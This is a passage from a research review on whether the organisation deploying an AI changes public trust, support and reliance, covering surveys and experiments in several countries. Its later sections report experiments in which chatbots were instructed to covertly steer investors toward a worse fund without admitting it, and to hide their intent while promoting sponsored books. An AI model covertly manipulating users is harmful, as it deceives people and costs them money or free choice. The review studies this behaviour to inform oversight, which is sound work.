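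But people who distrusted every organisation on the list would have given the same answer, as would people who wanted one that wasn't listed. The list omitted universities and the military, which Americans had trusted most in 2018. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) similarly combines two groups when it reports that many Americans were unsure which party they trusted on AI or trusted neither. The difference matters for deployers because a person with no opinion might accept an AI system from whichever organisation offers it first, while a person who has rejected them all might accept it from none. Separate answers for "don't know" and "I trust none of these" would have distinguished the two.

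The question also doesn't separate operating AI from overseeing it. Sargent and colleagues present the results as showing who should oversee advanced AI, but they asked who should manage and operate it, which is closer to the deployer's job. They chose this wording because they thought the public would find it easier than abstract questions about governance. A British customer could want Starling to run its assistant and the Financial Conduct Authority to oversee Starling, but couldn't express that with a single choice. Partnerships may have done well partly because they seem to offer both an operator and a watchdog.

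Views on monitoring did go with different choices. Sargent and colleagues used a multinomial logit, a regression that compares the odds of each answer with the odds of a baseline answer, here "none of the above". For the multinational partnership it gives:

log(P(multinational) / P(none of the above)) = 0.208 × importance of monitoring + other terms

The model measures how important people think monitoring is, on a scale up to 10, and controls for age, income, sex and views on US and Chinese leadership. Each extra point of importance goes with 23% higher odds of choosing the multinational partnership over "none of the above" (e^0.208 ≈ 1.23), 12% higher odds of choosing the US government and 9% lower odds of choosing private firms. People who most want monitoring are therefore less likely to choose companies, but the question mixes running AI with supervising it, so it is unclear whether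 they object to companies running AI or to companies supervising themselves.

### Trust in government and support for its AI

*Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) examined whether people who trust their government also support its use of AI. The study used an online survey from November 2024 and analysed the answers of the 987 respondents in the United Kingdom and 2,157 in Japan who had completed every relevant question. Respondents rated their support for AI performing "simple routine tasks" and "complex tasks" in public administration from 1 to 5, and their trust in government from 1 to 7.

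The table gives average support, followed by the extra support associated with each additional point of trust. The first set of estimates adjusts for age, sex, education, trust in other people, willingness to take risks and political leaning. The second also adjusts for whether people find AI frightening, think it has many benefits and know how it can help them.

| | UK, simple tasks | UK, complex tasks | Japan, simple tasks | Japan, complex tasks |
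|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average support (1–5) | 2.72 | 2.23 | 3.08 | 2.75 |
| Extra support per point of trust | 0.134 | 0.096 | 0.076 | 0.086 |
| The same, adjusted for attitudes to AI | 0.063 | 0.040 | 0.047 | 0.061 |

In the first set, support for AI in simple tasks would be about 0.8 points higher (6 × 0.134) for a British respondent with the highest trust in government than for an otherwise similar respondent with the lowest. In the second set, this gap falls to about 0.4 points. The gap was much larger for belief in AI's benefits, at about 2.1 points between the two ends of its scale.

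Pickering and colleagues call trust in government a robust and consistent predictor of support, which is somewhat too strong. Once they controlled for attitudes to AI, trust in government no longer significantly predicted British support for AI in complex tasks. When they classed people simply as supporters or non-supporters and controlled for the same attitudes, it was no longer significant in either country.

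The shrinkage has two possible explanations. People who trust their government may come to think well of AI because the government promotes it, in which case the second set of estimates leaves out part of trust's effect. Or people who like AI may be more trusting to begin with, in which case the first set overstates trust's effect. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations.

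Zhang and Dafoe found no such link in the United States, where confidence in companies, international bodies or the US government did not predict whether people supported developing AI. The studies differ in country and date, but perhaps more importantly, Pickering and colleagues related trust in government to support for AI in government, whereas Zhang and Dafoe related trust in particular organisations to support for AI in general. Trust in an organisation may predict support only for that organisation's own AI.

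### Why these correlations don't predict the effect of a new deployer

Every respondent in the UK and Japan study rated AI in public administration. The study compares people who trust the government more with people who trust it less, and no respondent said whether they would support the same system if a bank ran it.

Anna and Ben are hypothetical survey respondents. Anna likes new technology and tends to think well of institutions, so she rates her trust in the government at 6 and her support for its AI at 4. Ben is wary of both technology and institutions, and rates his trust and support at 2. Between them, each extra point of trust goes with half a point more support. If a bank then takes over the system and Anna's trust in the bank is only 2, the correlation predicts that her support will fall from 4 to 2. But if her support came from her liking for technology, it will stay at 4.

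Pew's 25-country survey suggests that this kind of general outlook is common. People who were more excited than concerned about AI tended to have more trust in the EU, the United States, China and their own country to regulate it. In Mexico, 56% of the more excited group trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 32% of the more concerned group. Nothing specific to China seems likely to explain that gap.

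The Melbourne study has the same weakness on a larger scale. Confidence in organisations to develop and use AI correlated with trust in AI systems (r = 0.54), acceptance of them (r = 0.52) and reported use (r = 0.40). In a further model, this confidence combined with the belief that current laws make AI safe was the strongest predictor of trust. But the confidence measure pools governments, companies, universities and hospitals, so it can't show what happens when one of them replaces another.

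Even if trust does cause support, changing the deployer can change more than the level of trust. People might object to a bank handling benefit claims no matter how much they trusted it with their savings. Researchers need vignette experiments that vary the deployer to measure its own effect.

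## Does naming a different deployer change public support?

Naming a different organisation changes what people say about an AI system, but usually not by much. The clearest evidence comes from American policing, where people trusted their local sheriff's office with AI more than the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), but were barely more supportive of the sheriff's office's plans. In Britain and India, people preferred government AI to AI from private companies, but those experiments partly varied who built the system instead of who ran it, so they are weaker evidence about deployers. Participants in all of these studies judged hypothetical systems, so the results concern attitudes, not reliance.

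### A sheriff's office or the FBI

In *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, Schiff, Schiff and colleagues asked 4,198 Americans to imagine that a law enforcement agency was considering an AI tool. The pollster Data for Progress ran the survey between November 2021 and January 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and weighted the answers to represent likely voters.

The eight descriptions differed in three details, each with two versions. The agency was either the respondent's local sheriff's office or the FBI. The tool either predicted where crime was likely to happen or reviewed the agency's own cases for signs of officer misconduct. Half of the descriptions added that the agency did not yet have the resources and expertise to use the tool fully. Each respondent read one description, chosen at random. Every description mentioned the concerns of researchers and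 non-profit groups about errors and privacy.

The sheriff's descriptions and the FBI's contained the same mix of tools and admissions. Schiff and colleagues could therefore pool them and estimate the effect of the agency with one regression:

answer = β₀ + β₁ × sheriff + other terms

Here "sheriff" is 1 for people who read about the sheriff's office and 0 for people who read about the FBI. β₁ is the average difference between the two groups, in points on a five-point scale. The other terms adjust for age, party, income and similar characteristics. In the table, the standardised effect is the difference divided by the typical spread of the answers. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

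| Question | Sheriff minus FBI | 95% interval | Standardised effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the agency to use the tool responsibly | +0.27 | 0.19 to 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Pay more in taxes to fund it | +0.14 | 0.06 to 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Share personal data to improve it | +0.12 | 0.04 to 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Support the plan to use it | +0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 | 0.06 |

A difference of 0.27 is the same as if 27 in every 100 people answered one point higher for the sheriff and everyone else answered the same for both agencies. The difference in support was only 0.07, or 7 in every 100 people, and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .066).

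Average support for the crime-prediction tool was 2.84 when the named deployer was the sheriff and 2.76 when it was the FBI. Both scores are slightly below the neutral midpoint of 3, so naming the more trusted deployer did not turn mild opposition into approval. Someone can trust the sheriff to use the tool responsibly and still not want it, so pollsters can't measure support for an AI just by measuring trust in its deployer.

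The questions on taxes and data were meant to come closer to measuring behaviour, because saying yes means agreeing to give something up. About 42% of those who read about the FBI strongly opposed paying or sharing data, compared with 35% of those who read about the sheriff. But nobody actually paid or handed over data, so these are still stated attitudes. Some respondents may also have preferred a tax for the sheriff because the money would stay in their county, regardless of what it paid for.

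Schiff and colleagues controlled for how warmly respondents felt towards policing agencies, but they asked about this after respondents had read the description. If reading about the FBI changed those feelings, the adjustment could distort the estimate of the agency's effect. The distortion is probably small, because the results barely changed when they ran the analysis without any adjustments, both with and without the survey weights.

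### How much of the gap is party loyalty?

The results differed greatly by political identification, which the average does not show. In an exploratory analysis, Republicans trusted the sheriff with AI 0.64 points more than the FBI, and strong Republicans 0.58 points more. Strong Democrats trusted the FBI slightly more, by 0.09 points. The remaining groups also preferred the sheriff, and the preference grew with Republican identification.

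Party loyalty therefore explains much of the size of the gap, but probably not all of it. If it explained all of it, weaker Democrats should have been indifferent or preferred the FBI, but they leaned towards the sheriff.

Most American sheriffs identify as Republicans, and at the time of the survey the FBI answered to a Democratic president. Schiff and colleagues thought that Republicans' preference for the sheriff might have grown after the survey, because in August 2022 the FBI searched Donald Trump's Florida estate for classified documents, which Republicans heavily criticized. But Trump has since returned to the presidency, and the partisan shift in the Pew surveys suggests that repeating the experiment today could show a much smaller gap among Republicans and a larger one among Democrats.

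Schiff and colleagues had expected the sheriff to do better for a different reason, which they call bureaucratic proximity. Local officials know their community and meet its members more often, so residents may trust them to make suitable decisions. The result is consistent with this idea but does not establish it, because the experiment compared only one local agency with one national one. The sheriff and the FBI also differ in their party associations and in the kind of place they bring to mind, since cities more often have police chiefs, as Schiff and colleagues point out. Comparing a sheriff's office with a city police department, both local, would help separate closeness from politics.

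People's feelings about the police were also a poor guide to their support for police AI. Democrats rated the police about 16 points lower on a 100-point scale than Republicans did, yet strong Democrats supported the AI tools more than strong Republicans. Strong Democrats' average support was 3.08 for the misconduct tool and 2.99 for crime prediction, compared with 2.58 and 2.70 among strong Republicans. Schiff and colleagues suggest that Democrats' generally warmer view of AI may outweigh their doubts about the police, or that some Democrats would prefer a biased algorithm to a biased officer.

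### An agency that admits it is not ready

Respondents cared who ran the tool but hardly reacted to whether that organisation could run it well. When the FBI admitted that it lacked resources and expertise, average trust fell by 0.02 points and average support rose by 0.02, both indistinguishable from zero. The same admission did not hurt the sheriff's office more than the FBI, although sheriffs' offices usually have far less money and far fewer technical staff.

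Schiff and colleagues find this worrying because an agency's capacity determines whether it can use AI effectively and responsibly. If the public ignores capacity, unprepared agencies face little public pressure.

The wording gives some reason for caution, because the agency made the admission itself and added that it hoped to make full use of the tool in future. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the admission lowers the agency's apparent ability, but being candid may raise its apparent integrity, and the two effects could cancel out. Some people may also have read the admission as a request for funding; willingness to pay taxes rose very slightly, though not significantly. A report by an outside auditor that the agency had mishandled a similar tool would be a harder test.

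Support was also about the same on average whether the AI monitored police officers for misconduct or predicted crime to direct officers to neighbourhoods. Republicans were relatively more supportive of crime prediction and Democrats of misconduct detection, and these differences partly offset each other. Black respondents supported crime prediction somewhat less relative to misconduct detection than other respondents did (p = .049), but they did not differ significantly on trust, taxes or data.

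### A British visa system built by government, company or university

A conjoint experiment can measure how much the organisation matters compared with other features of the same system. *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) reports one with 2,143 people in the UK in December 2019. In each of five rounds, respondents saw two ways the Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, might use an algorithm to help decide on work visas, and picked the one they preferred.

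The researchers randomised whether the algorithm's developer was the Home Office, a private company or university researchers, but the deployer was always the Home Office. Some respondents may still have thought that a company that built the algorithm would also help run it.

| Change to the visa system | Effect on its chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 99% of the algorithm's decisions correct, instead of 80% | +18 |
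| 90% correct, instead of 80% | +8 |
| Cost of £1,000 per application, instead of £10 | −20 |
| No right of appeal | −9 |
| A private company as developer, instead of the Home Office | −5 |
| An official makes 75% of the decision, instead of none | +4 |
| Details of the algorithm unavailable | −3 |
| University researchers as developer, instead of the Home Office | −1 (not significant) |

Respondents always chose one of two systems, so the average system was chosen half the time. They chose a system built by a company about five percentage points less often than one built by the Home Office, averaged over every combination of the other features. A better product can overcome this penalty. If the effects add up, a company's algorithm that is right 90% of the time would have a three-point advantage over a Home Office algorithm that is right 80% of the time (+8 for accuracy, −5 for being built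 by a company).

Horvath and colleagues found that having a private developer lowered public support by about the same amount whether officials made most of the decision or none of it. They had expected people to mind a company's involvement less if an official made more of the decision.

Universities rank high in opinion polls, but they had no advantage over a government ministry in the visa experiment. One possible reason is that poll respondents who say they trust universities are partly guessing that university AI would be accurate and fair. Horvath and colleagues told people how accurate each system was and whether applicants could appeal, so people had less to infer from the deployer's name. The Home Office may also have seemed the natural body to build a visa system.

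Respondents had to pick one of the two systems even if they rejected every use of AI in immigration, so the percentages show which developers people prefer, not how many people would accept any of them. Respondents also rated how fair each system was. The private company again did worse than the Home Office, while the university did no better or worse than the Home Office.

Who developed an AI can also affect how much the public blames the government when something goes wrong. In the Dutch survey experiment reported in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, with 2,483 participants, people held a public body more responsible for a discriminatory algorithm if the body had developed it in-house than if an outside party had. Together with the British result, this suggests that governments have an awkward incentive to buy AI from companies, since they may lose a little support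 at first but escape some of the blame later. The two experiments asked about different things in different countries, so nobody has yet observed both effects in the same public.

### Public and private AI in India

An experiment at two of India's leading institutions compared support for public-sector and private-sector AI across several uses. The participants were 192 students, 108 in technology and 84 in law. Each read six descriptions and rated their support from 1 to 5. Half of the students read only about AI from the public sector, and the other half read only about AI from the private sector.

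In three of the descriptions, both the developer and the deployer changed: facial recognition to prevent thefts at cash machines, facial recognition to catch fare dodgers on the metro, and software that screens for skin cancer. In the other three, only the developer changed, because changing the deployer would have been unrealistic. Courts always deployed the language model that assists judges and the tool that assesses risk in bail decisions. Internet providers, nearly all of them private in India, always deployed the software that filters hate speech.

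Students supported the public-sector version significantly more in every case except the hate-speech filter. Much of this difference came from the technology students. The law students also mostly supported the public-sector version more, but only one of those differences was significant, possibly because there were few law students.

The comments students wrote beside their ratings suggest this was partly because they doubted companies' motives more than their competence. Many objected to companies profiting from public services. They also worried about how companies would use personal data and whether private hospitals would charge so much for AI screening that only the rich would benefit.

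In the exception, law students were more favourable to a filter from the private sector, and some feared that a government would use it to silence critics. This fits the other results, because in each case the students were wary of whichever organisation stood to gain from misusing the tool, whether a company that could sell health data or a government that could block dissent. If that reading is right, the preferred type of organisation depends on the job. But the filter was one of the cases in which only the developer changed, so the students were objecting to government-built software run by a private internet provider. They might have objected more strongly to a government that ran the filter itself.

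Each student was in the public or the private group for all six descriptions, so the six results are not independent. If one group had more AI enthusiasts by chance, that would skew all six comparisons in the same direction. The researchers checked that the groups had similar backgrounds, which makes this less likely. With fewer than 100 students in each group, only fairly large differences could be statistically significant. If ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, which is common on such scales, a difference would have to be around a third of a point. Significant differences found in small samples also tend to be overestimates.

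Most importantly, students at elite institutions do not represent the Indian public. They volunteered, they were mostly urban and well off, and many will go on to build or regulate such systems. Even the two student groups disagreed sharply. Law students' average support was below the midpoint for everything except cancer screening, while technology students were neutral or favourable to everything except the two uses in court. A sample of farmers or shopkeepers could easily differ from both.

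### What a name may imply

The vignette experiment by Prissé and colleagues helps show how much the assumptions people attach to a name such as "private company" could matter. They recruited 600 people in Singapore through Telegram groups in February 2024. Each effect below is the difference, in points on the study's rating scale, between a description and the least favourable one for the same trait.

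A company that fully explained how its technology works scored 1.82 points higher than one that explained nothing, and one that gave selective explanations scored 0.87 higher. A company that saw benefits for society and took account of customers' feedback gained 1.52 points, while one that saw benefits but ignored the feedback gained 0.69. International standards added 0.62 points and national standards 0.47, compared with the company's own rules. Technology that could cope with many complex environments added just 0.14.

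In a second task, participants chose between two companies that were average except for one trait each. When the traits were favourable, participants chose the company with full explanations in 72% of its comparisons, the benevolent company in 65%, and the company with the most versatile technology in 38%. A company that was benevolent and gave full explanations scored about 0.4 points more than the separate effects of the two traits would predict. Prissé and colleagues took this to mean that people believe a company's good intentions more readily when its conduct supports them.

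If people assume that a university explains its work and a company hides it, the Singapore results would predict a gap in public support between the two even when neither description mentions openness, and a smaller gap when both are described as equally open. Prissé and colleagues did not test this because all of their organisations were companies. A direct test would describe a university, a company and a ministry as having the same traits and measure whether public support still differed.

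The finding that benevolence affects trust the most may not be specific to AI. In conjoint experiments on governments in Britain, Croatia, Spain, Argentina and France that didn't mention AI, benevolence also had the largest effect on trust, ahead of competence and integrity.

The visa experiment seems to contradict this, since accuracy there mattered far more than transparency. This may be partly because Horvath and colleagues gave people numbers. People can picture what a rise from 80% to 99% of decisions correct would mean for applicants. The descriptions in Singapore mentioned "complex environments", which is hard to picture, and American respondents read only that an agency lacked resources and expertise. People may care a lot about competence when they can see what it means in practice. The questions also differed, since trust in a company depends on its character, whereas people choosing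 between two visa systems are prompted to think about results.

### Domestic and foreign AI

Experimenters have also begun to vary the nationality attached to an AI. Cheng (2026) attributed an identical model to the respondents' own nation, a rival foreign power or an international open-source community, and described its performance as the same in each case. In a separate survey experiment, messages that presented foreign technology as a threat significantly lowered people's positive feelings towards the foreign AI. Cheng concluded that people judge AI partly by the geopolitical identity it represents. In *The Domestic AI Advantage* (2026), consumers were also more likely to adopt content from domestic AI than from foreign AI.

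These labels describe where a model comes from, so they are closer to naming the developer than the deployer. When a Spanish bank uses an American model, its Spanish customers deal with a domestic deployer and a foreign developer, and it is unclear which nationality would matter more to them. The threat messages suggest, however, that a national preference can change with the news, as can the partisan part of the gap between the sheriff and the FBI. An estimate made during a trade dispute may therefore not hold a few years later.

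### Is it about AI at all?

People who trust the sheriff's AI more than the FBI's may trust the sheriff more in general. Schiff and colleagues note that earlier research typically finds that Americans support local government more than national government and prefer crime prevention to be controlled locally. Some of that preference probably carries over to AI. But they also cite research on drones in which people preferred federal and state regulation to local control, especially for police use, so the preference for local government evidently doesn't extend to every technology.

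To find out, an experimenter needs to vary two things together: the organisation, and whether it uses AI or people for the task. The part of the effect that is specific to AI is then a difference between two differences:

AI-specific effect = (sheriff's AI − FBI's AI) − (sheriff's staff − FBI's staff)

Schiff and colleagues found that people trusted AI used by a sheriff 0.27 points more than AI used by the FBI. If people also trusted the sheriff's human analysts 0.25 points more than the FBI's (an invented figure), the AI-specific effect would be only 0.02, and the rest of the gap would reflect greater trust in the sheriff generally. If people trusted both sets of analysts equally, the whole 0.27 would be specific to AI.

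Few experiments on deployers include a non-AI comparison. The policing and visa experiments described AI in every version. In India, the researchers placed descriptions of other technologies between the AI ones, but only to disguise the study's purpose, and they did not score the answers about them.

Experiments that do include human decisions tend to keep the deployer fixed. In the British experiment in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), people read about tax, welfare or bail decisions made by humans or by AI. The AI descriptions gave either its benefits alone or its benefits and a risk, such as the difficulty of contesting a decision. This design can show whether AI raises or lowers trust in government, but not whether it would do the same for a bank. In the Dutch experiment on discrimination, people held public bodies just as responsible for an algorithm's discrimination as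 for a person's, so they seem to have blamed the organisation regardless of whether it used an algorithm.

The full design is probably rare partly because of the cost of the large sample it needs. If Schiff and colleagues had given half of their 4,198 respondents descriptions of human analysts, the standard error of the AI-specific effect on trust would have been about 0.08 points, compared with roughly 0.04 for their sheriff–FBI comparison. Even with that many respondents, the study would probably have missed an AI-specific effect smaller than 0.2 points, and the total effect was only 0.27.

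The deployer may also matter more when more is at stake for the respondent. *When citizens meet the chatbot* (Alishani and Homburg, 2025) found no relationship in Estonia between people's trust in government and their intention to use its chatbots. Intended use was instead related to how useful people thought the chatbots were and how much they trusted the technology. In a German survey of 2,661 people about crime prediction and skin cancer screening, acceptance was strongly related to trust in the organisation behind the algorithm and much less to the algorithm's performance. Neither result comes from randomly varying the deployer, and the two countries differ in many ways. But asking a chatbot about a form carries little risk, while a wrong prediction about crime or cancer can do serious harm, so people have more reason to care who is responsible for it.

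## Do people follow AI advice less when its provider profits from it or is foreign?

In the few relevant experiments, people mostly did not follow AI advice less when its provider might profit from it or was foreign. Investors followed a chatbot about as often when it came from a bank that might profit from their choice as when no organisation was attached to it. Americans shifted their opinions by similar amounts after debating a "Chinese" chatbot and an "American" one. Neither result rules out a modest effect, and in two other experiments people resisted a chatbot noticeably more once they learned which way it leaned. The investment experiment measured reliance, because the investors' earnings depended on their choices, whereas the debates measured attitudes, because nobody had to act on their changed opinions.

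### Two funds, one of them always worse

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) gave online participants an investment decision with a single right answer. In each of six periods, each investor received 100 units of experimental money (400 units were worth £1), put between 15 and 100 units into an index fund, and left the rest in a savings account that paid no interest. The index had a 70% chance of rising by 30% each period and a 30% chance of falling by 10%.

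Having fixed the amount, investors picked one of two funds that tracked this index. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and took 9% of the final value. Fund B charged 6 units per purchase and took 3%. The payout from either fund is:

payout = (amount per period − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee) × growth factor

The growth factor depends on the index but is the same for both funds, so the fees alone decide which one pays more. For someone who invests 45 units, the other two terms multiply to 43 × 0.91 = 39.13 for fund A and 39 × 0.97 = 37.83 for fund B, so A is better however the index moves. For someone who invests all 100, they come to 89.18 for A and 91.18 for B, so B is better. B becomes the better fund above about 66.7 units. Investors saw the exact fees only after setting the amount, so advice could affect only their choice of fund, and no attitude to risk could justify choosing the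 worse one.

Three hundred of the investors chose without advice. Three groups of 600 first exchanged messages with a neutrally described chatbot, a chatbot provided by their "bank", or another participant who played a financial adviser. Both chatbots ran on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. Greubel and colleagues told both chatbots to steer each investor subtly towards a randomly drawn fund and never to admit it. When tested without those instructions, the model found the better fund 99% of the time, so its bad advice came from the instructions, not poor arithmetic.

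In the bank version, another participant stood in for the bank and earned a £2.50 bonus if the investor chose the promoted fund. Investors knew that this bonus depended on their choice. The human advisers could also earn £2.50, and investors knew the advisers had a bonus at stake.

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. With advice, the share depended heavily on which fund the adviser promoted:

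| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot, disclosed interest | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay adviser on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional adviser on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Before collecting data, Greubel and colleagues predicted that investors would be warier of the bank's chatbot than of the neutral one and follow it less, whichever fund it promoted. However, the two chatbots had almost the same effect on which fund investors chose. Compared with no advice, the neutral chatbot raised the share choosing the better fund by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted that fund (standard error 3.5) and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the other (standard error 3.6).

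Investors followed human advisers less than they followed chatbots. The bank's chatbot moved them 9.9 points further towards the better fund than lay advisers did (standard error 2.8), and 13.6 points further towards the worse one (standard error 4.1). Since investors knew in both cases that somebody might profit, the disclosed interest alone can't explain the gap. Professional advisers, whom the researchers recruited for a smaller exploratory group of 200 investors, came closer to matching the chatbots' influence.

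Being able to choose well alone gave investors little protection against bad advice. Among those who put in 67 units or more, 87.7% chose the better fund unaided, but only 48.4% did when the neutral chatbot promoted the worse fund, and 47.9% when the bank's chatbot did. These investors had more financial knowledge on average, but the bank's name made no visible difference to their choices. Investors who put in less had much more to gain from good advice. Only 28.1% of them chose the better fund unaided, compared with at least 74% when either chatbot promoted it.

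### How large an effect could the bank label still have?

A difference that isn't significant may be small, or the experiment may have been too imprecise to detect it. Confidence intervals help to distinguish these cases. The table compares the share of participants who chose the better fund with the bank's chatbot and with the neutral one. Its 95% intervals, calculated from the published standard errors, extend about 1.96 standard errors either side of each estimate.

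| Fund promoted | Bank minus neutral, in points | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better fund | +2.8 | 2.5 | −2.1 to +7.7 |
| Better fund, adjusted for investors' characteristics | +2.6 | 2.5 | −2.3 to +7.5 |
| Worse fund | +0.8 | 4.0 | −7.0 to +8.6 |
| Worse fund, adjusted for investors' characteristics | +3.2 | 3.9 | −4.4 to +10.8 |

If the bank's name protected people from bad advice, the two rows for the worse fund would show positive numbers. The experiment can't rule out that the name kept about 9 in 100 investors from being misled, or 11 after the adjustment. Bad advice from the neutral chatbot misled about 30 in 100, so the bank's name could have prevented about a third of the harm without being detected.

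The limit is tighter if wariness of a bank makes people discount all its advice, good and bad. The chatbot's total influence is then the gap between the two columns of the results table, which was 52.8 points for the neutral chatbot and 54.8 for the bank's. Combining the standard errors gives a 95% interval for the difference of roughly −7 to +11 points, so general distrust of the bank could have removed at most about 7 of the chatbot's 53 points. This supports the conclusion that distrust had no large effect, but doesn't rule out a small one. Greubel and colleagues tested whether the chatbots differed, but didn't run an equivalence test to check whether any difference was too small to matter.

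### What the investors knew about the bank

Investors also weren't randomly assigned to the bank's chatbot or the neutral one, a weakness that standard errors don't capture. Greubel and colleagues randomized which fund was promoted to each investor, but they ran the treatments one after another over several weekdays because some needed live pairing. The two chatbot groups happened to be fairly similar, with average ages of 31.8 and 30.2, and with 44.5% and 41.5% from Europe. Adjusting for such differences barely changed the estimates. The lay-adviser group was less similar, with 54.3% from Europe, so the comparison between people and chatbots needs more caution than the one between the two chatbots.

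Investors also saw the bank's name and the news of its bonus together. A bank may seem better at choosing funds than an anonymous chatbot but less concerned with the customer's interests. If the name raised confidence by as much as the bonus lowered it, investors would have behaved as they did. Two more groups would separate the two effects, one with a bank that had nothing to gain and one with a neutral chatbot whose unnamed owner stood to profit.

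More importantly, investors didn't know which fund paid the bank. They knew only that their choice affected the bonus, and could have thought it was a reward for customers choosing well. *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal* (Sah and Feiler, 2020), a study of human advisers, found that disclosing a conflict of interest made people think worse of an adviser's character, even when the advice was good and people had all the information they needed to judge it. But when the advice went against the adviser's interest, the disclosure also worked in the adviser's favour. Greubel and colleagues' investors couldn't tell whether the chatbot's recommendation served the bank's interest or went against it, so they had no firm basis for either reaction.

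The investors' ratings afterwards show no sign of a penalty for the bank's chatbot. Their satisfaction with the advice averaged 3.87 out of 5 for the bank's chatbot and 3.93 for the neutral one, and they rated the advice's influence on their choice at 3.39 for both. These stated attitudes match the investors' behaviour in this case.

In a press release, the University of Bayreuth (2026) concluded from the experiment that disclosing conflicts of interest offered little protection against poor decisions. This is true of the vague disclosure used in the experiment, which did not test a more specific one, such as a notice that the bank earned money only from fund A.

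The stakes were also tiny. Under the payment rule, choosing the worse fund cost someone who invested all 100 units about 6 pence on average. A real difference in fees, compounded over thirty years of saving, can cost thousands of pounds, and people might then look harder at who is advising them. The study also involved no real bank with a reputation or branches. The label was just "bank", and the beneficiary was a stranger on the same survey platform.

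*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) reports a field experiment with customers of a large European savings bank. They were more likely to follow investment advice when a human banker had the final say over the AI's proposals than when the AI advised alone, especially on riskier investments. Every customer dealt with the same bank, so the experiment doesn't test whether they would have followed advice from another deployer more often. It does suggest that who is responsible for the advice matters to people with their own savings at stake, at least when the difference is between a banker and an AI.

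### Labels on sponsored books

A deployer can also profit by selling space in its recommendations. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book to receive from a real Kindle catalogue. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top. Others talked to a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The chatbot either listed sponsored books first in neutral language or argued for them.

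One group read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label on each sponsored book. For another group, the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent to promote them.

| How participants chose | Picked a sponsored book | 95% interval | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 18.3 to 26.5 | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 22.5 to 31.2 | 3.6% |
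| Chatbot that persuades | 61.2% | 56.4 to 65.9 | 17.9% |
| Chatbot that persuades, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 50.6 to 60.4 | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that persuades and hides its intent | 40.7% | 35.9 to 45.5 | 9.5% |

Random picks would have landed on a sponsored book 20% of the time, so the search page had little influence on what people chose. The chatbot that tried to persuade people tripled the rate. Labels and a warning lowered the chatbot's success by 5.7 percentage points, but this drop was not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.47).

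The labels may have had more effect than that p-value suggests. The estimated fall was 5.7 points, and the published standard errors give a 95% interval from a fall of 12.5 points to a rise of 1.1. Without the correction, the estimate is about 1.6 standard errors from zero, which is weak evidence for a small effect. Even a fall of 12.5 points would have left the chatbot far more influential than the search page.

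The detection score is the percentage of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. The group that had read the warning and seen the labels scored only 35.1%. Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's behaviour.

Participants could also swap their book for a $1 bonus, and between 30% and 39% kept the book. Salvi and colleagues then told participants the experiment's purpose and which books were sponsored, and offered the swap again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in all three groups with a persuading chatbot, compared with 1.2 points among those who had used the search page. It fell by 5.0 points even among participants who had seen the labels all along, so they evidently learned something from the full explanation that they had not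 learned from the labels.

This experiment tested the disclosure of sponsorship. It did not vary who participants were told ran the chatbot, such as a bookshop or a public library. The commercial interest was also less damaging than in the fund experiment. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse on average than the rest, and a reader could notice and understand the label and still reasonably want the book.

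### A chatbot introduced as American or Chinese

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, tested whether a chatbot is less persuasive when people are told it comes from a rival country. In April 2026, 403 US adults read about a new AI model, either "DiscoveryAI" from an American company or "ZhengheAI" from a Chinese one. Everyone then debated the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which argued against their opinion over three rounds. The topic was either whether some government surveillance is necessary for national security or whether social media makes people stupid.

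Participants' average agreement with the chatbot rose from 25.4 before the debate to 35.8 after it, on a scale from 0 to 100. The label did not significantly affect this increase (p = 0.30).

It did affect what people said about the chatbot before the debate. Liu and colleagues measured two kinds of trust with questions derived from Mayer and colleagues' model: "human-like trust", which combines benevolence and integrity, and "functionality trust", which is confidence in the system's competence. Human-like trust was 0.26 standard deviations lower for the Chinese model, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.46 calculated from the test statistic. Functionality trust was practically the same for both models, with an interval for the difference of about −0.20 to 0.19. After the debate, participants rated the two models as about equally objective, though the researchers couldn't establish that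 those ratings were equivalent.

Unlike Greubel and colleagues, Liu and colleagues followed up their null result for persuasion with an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference large enough to matter in either direction. They set the limit at 0.28 standard deviations, the smallest effect the study had the power to detect, and the data narrowly ruled out anything larger (p = 0.037).

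The test's limit of 0.28 standard deviations is about 5 points on the opinion scale, half the average shift of about 10. A Chinese label that cut the shift from 13 points to 8 would therefore count as equivalent. The observed gap was about 2 points. The researchers also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, and found the data 12 times as likely if the label had no effect as if it had one. For the political topic alone the factor was 3.5, which is much weaker support, and neither topic had enough participants for a conclusive equivalence test of its own.

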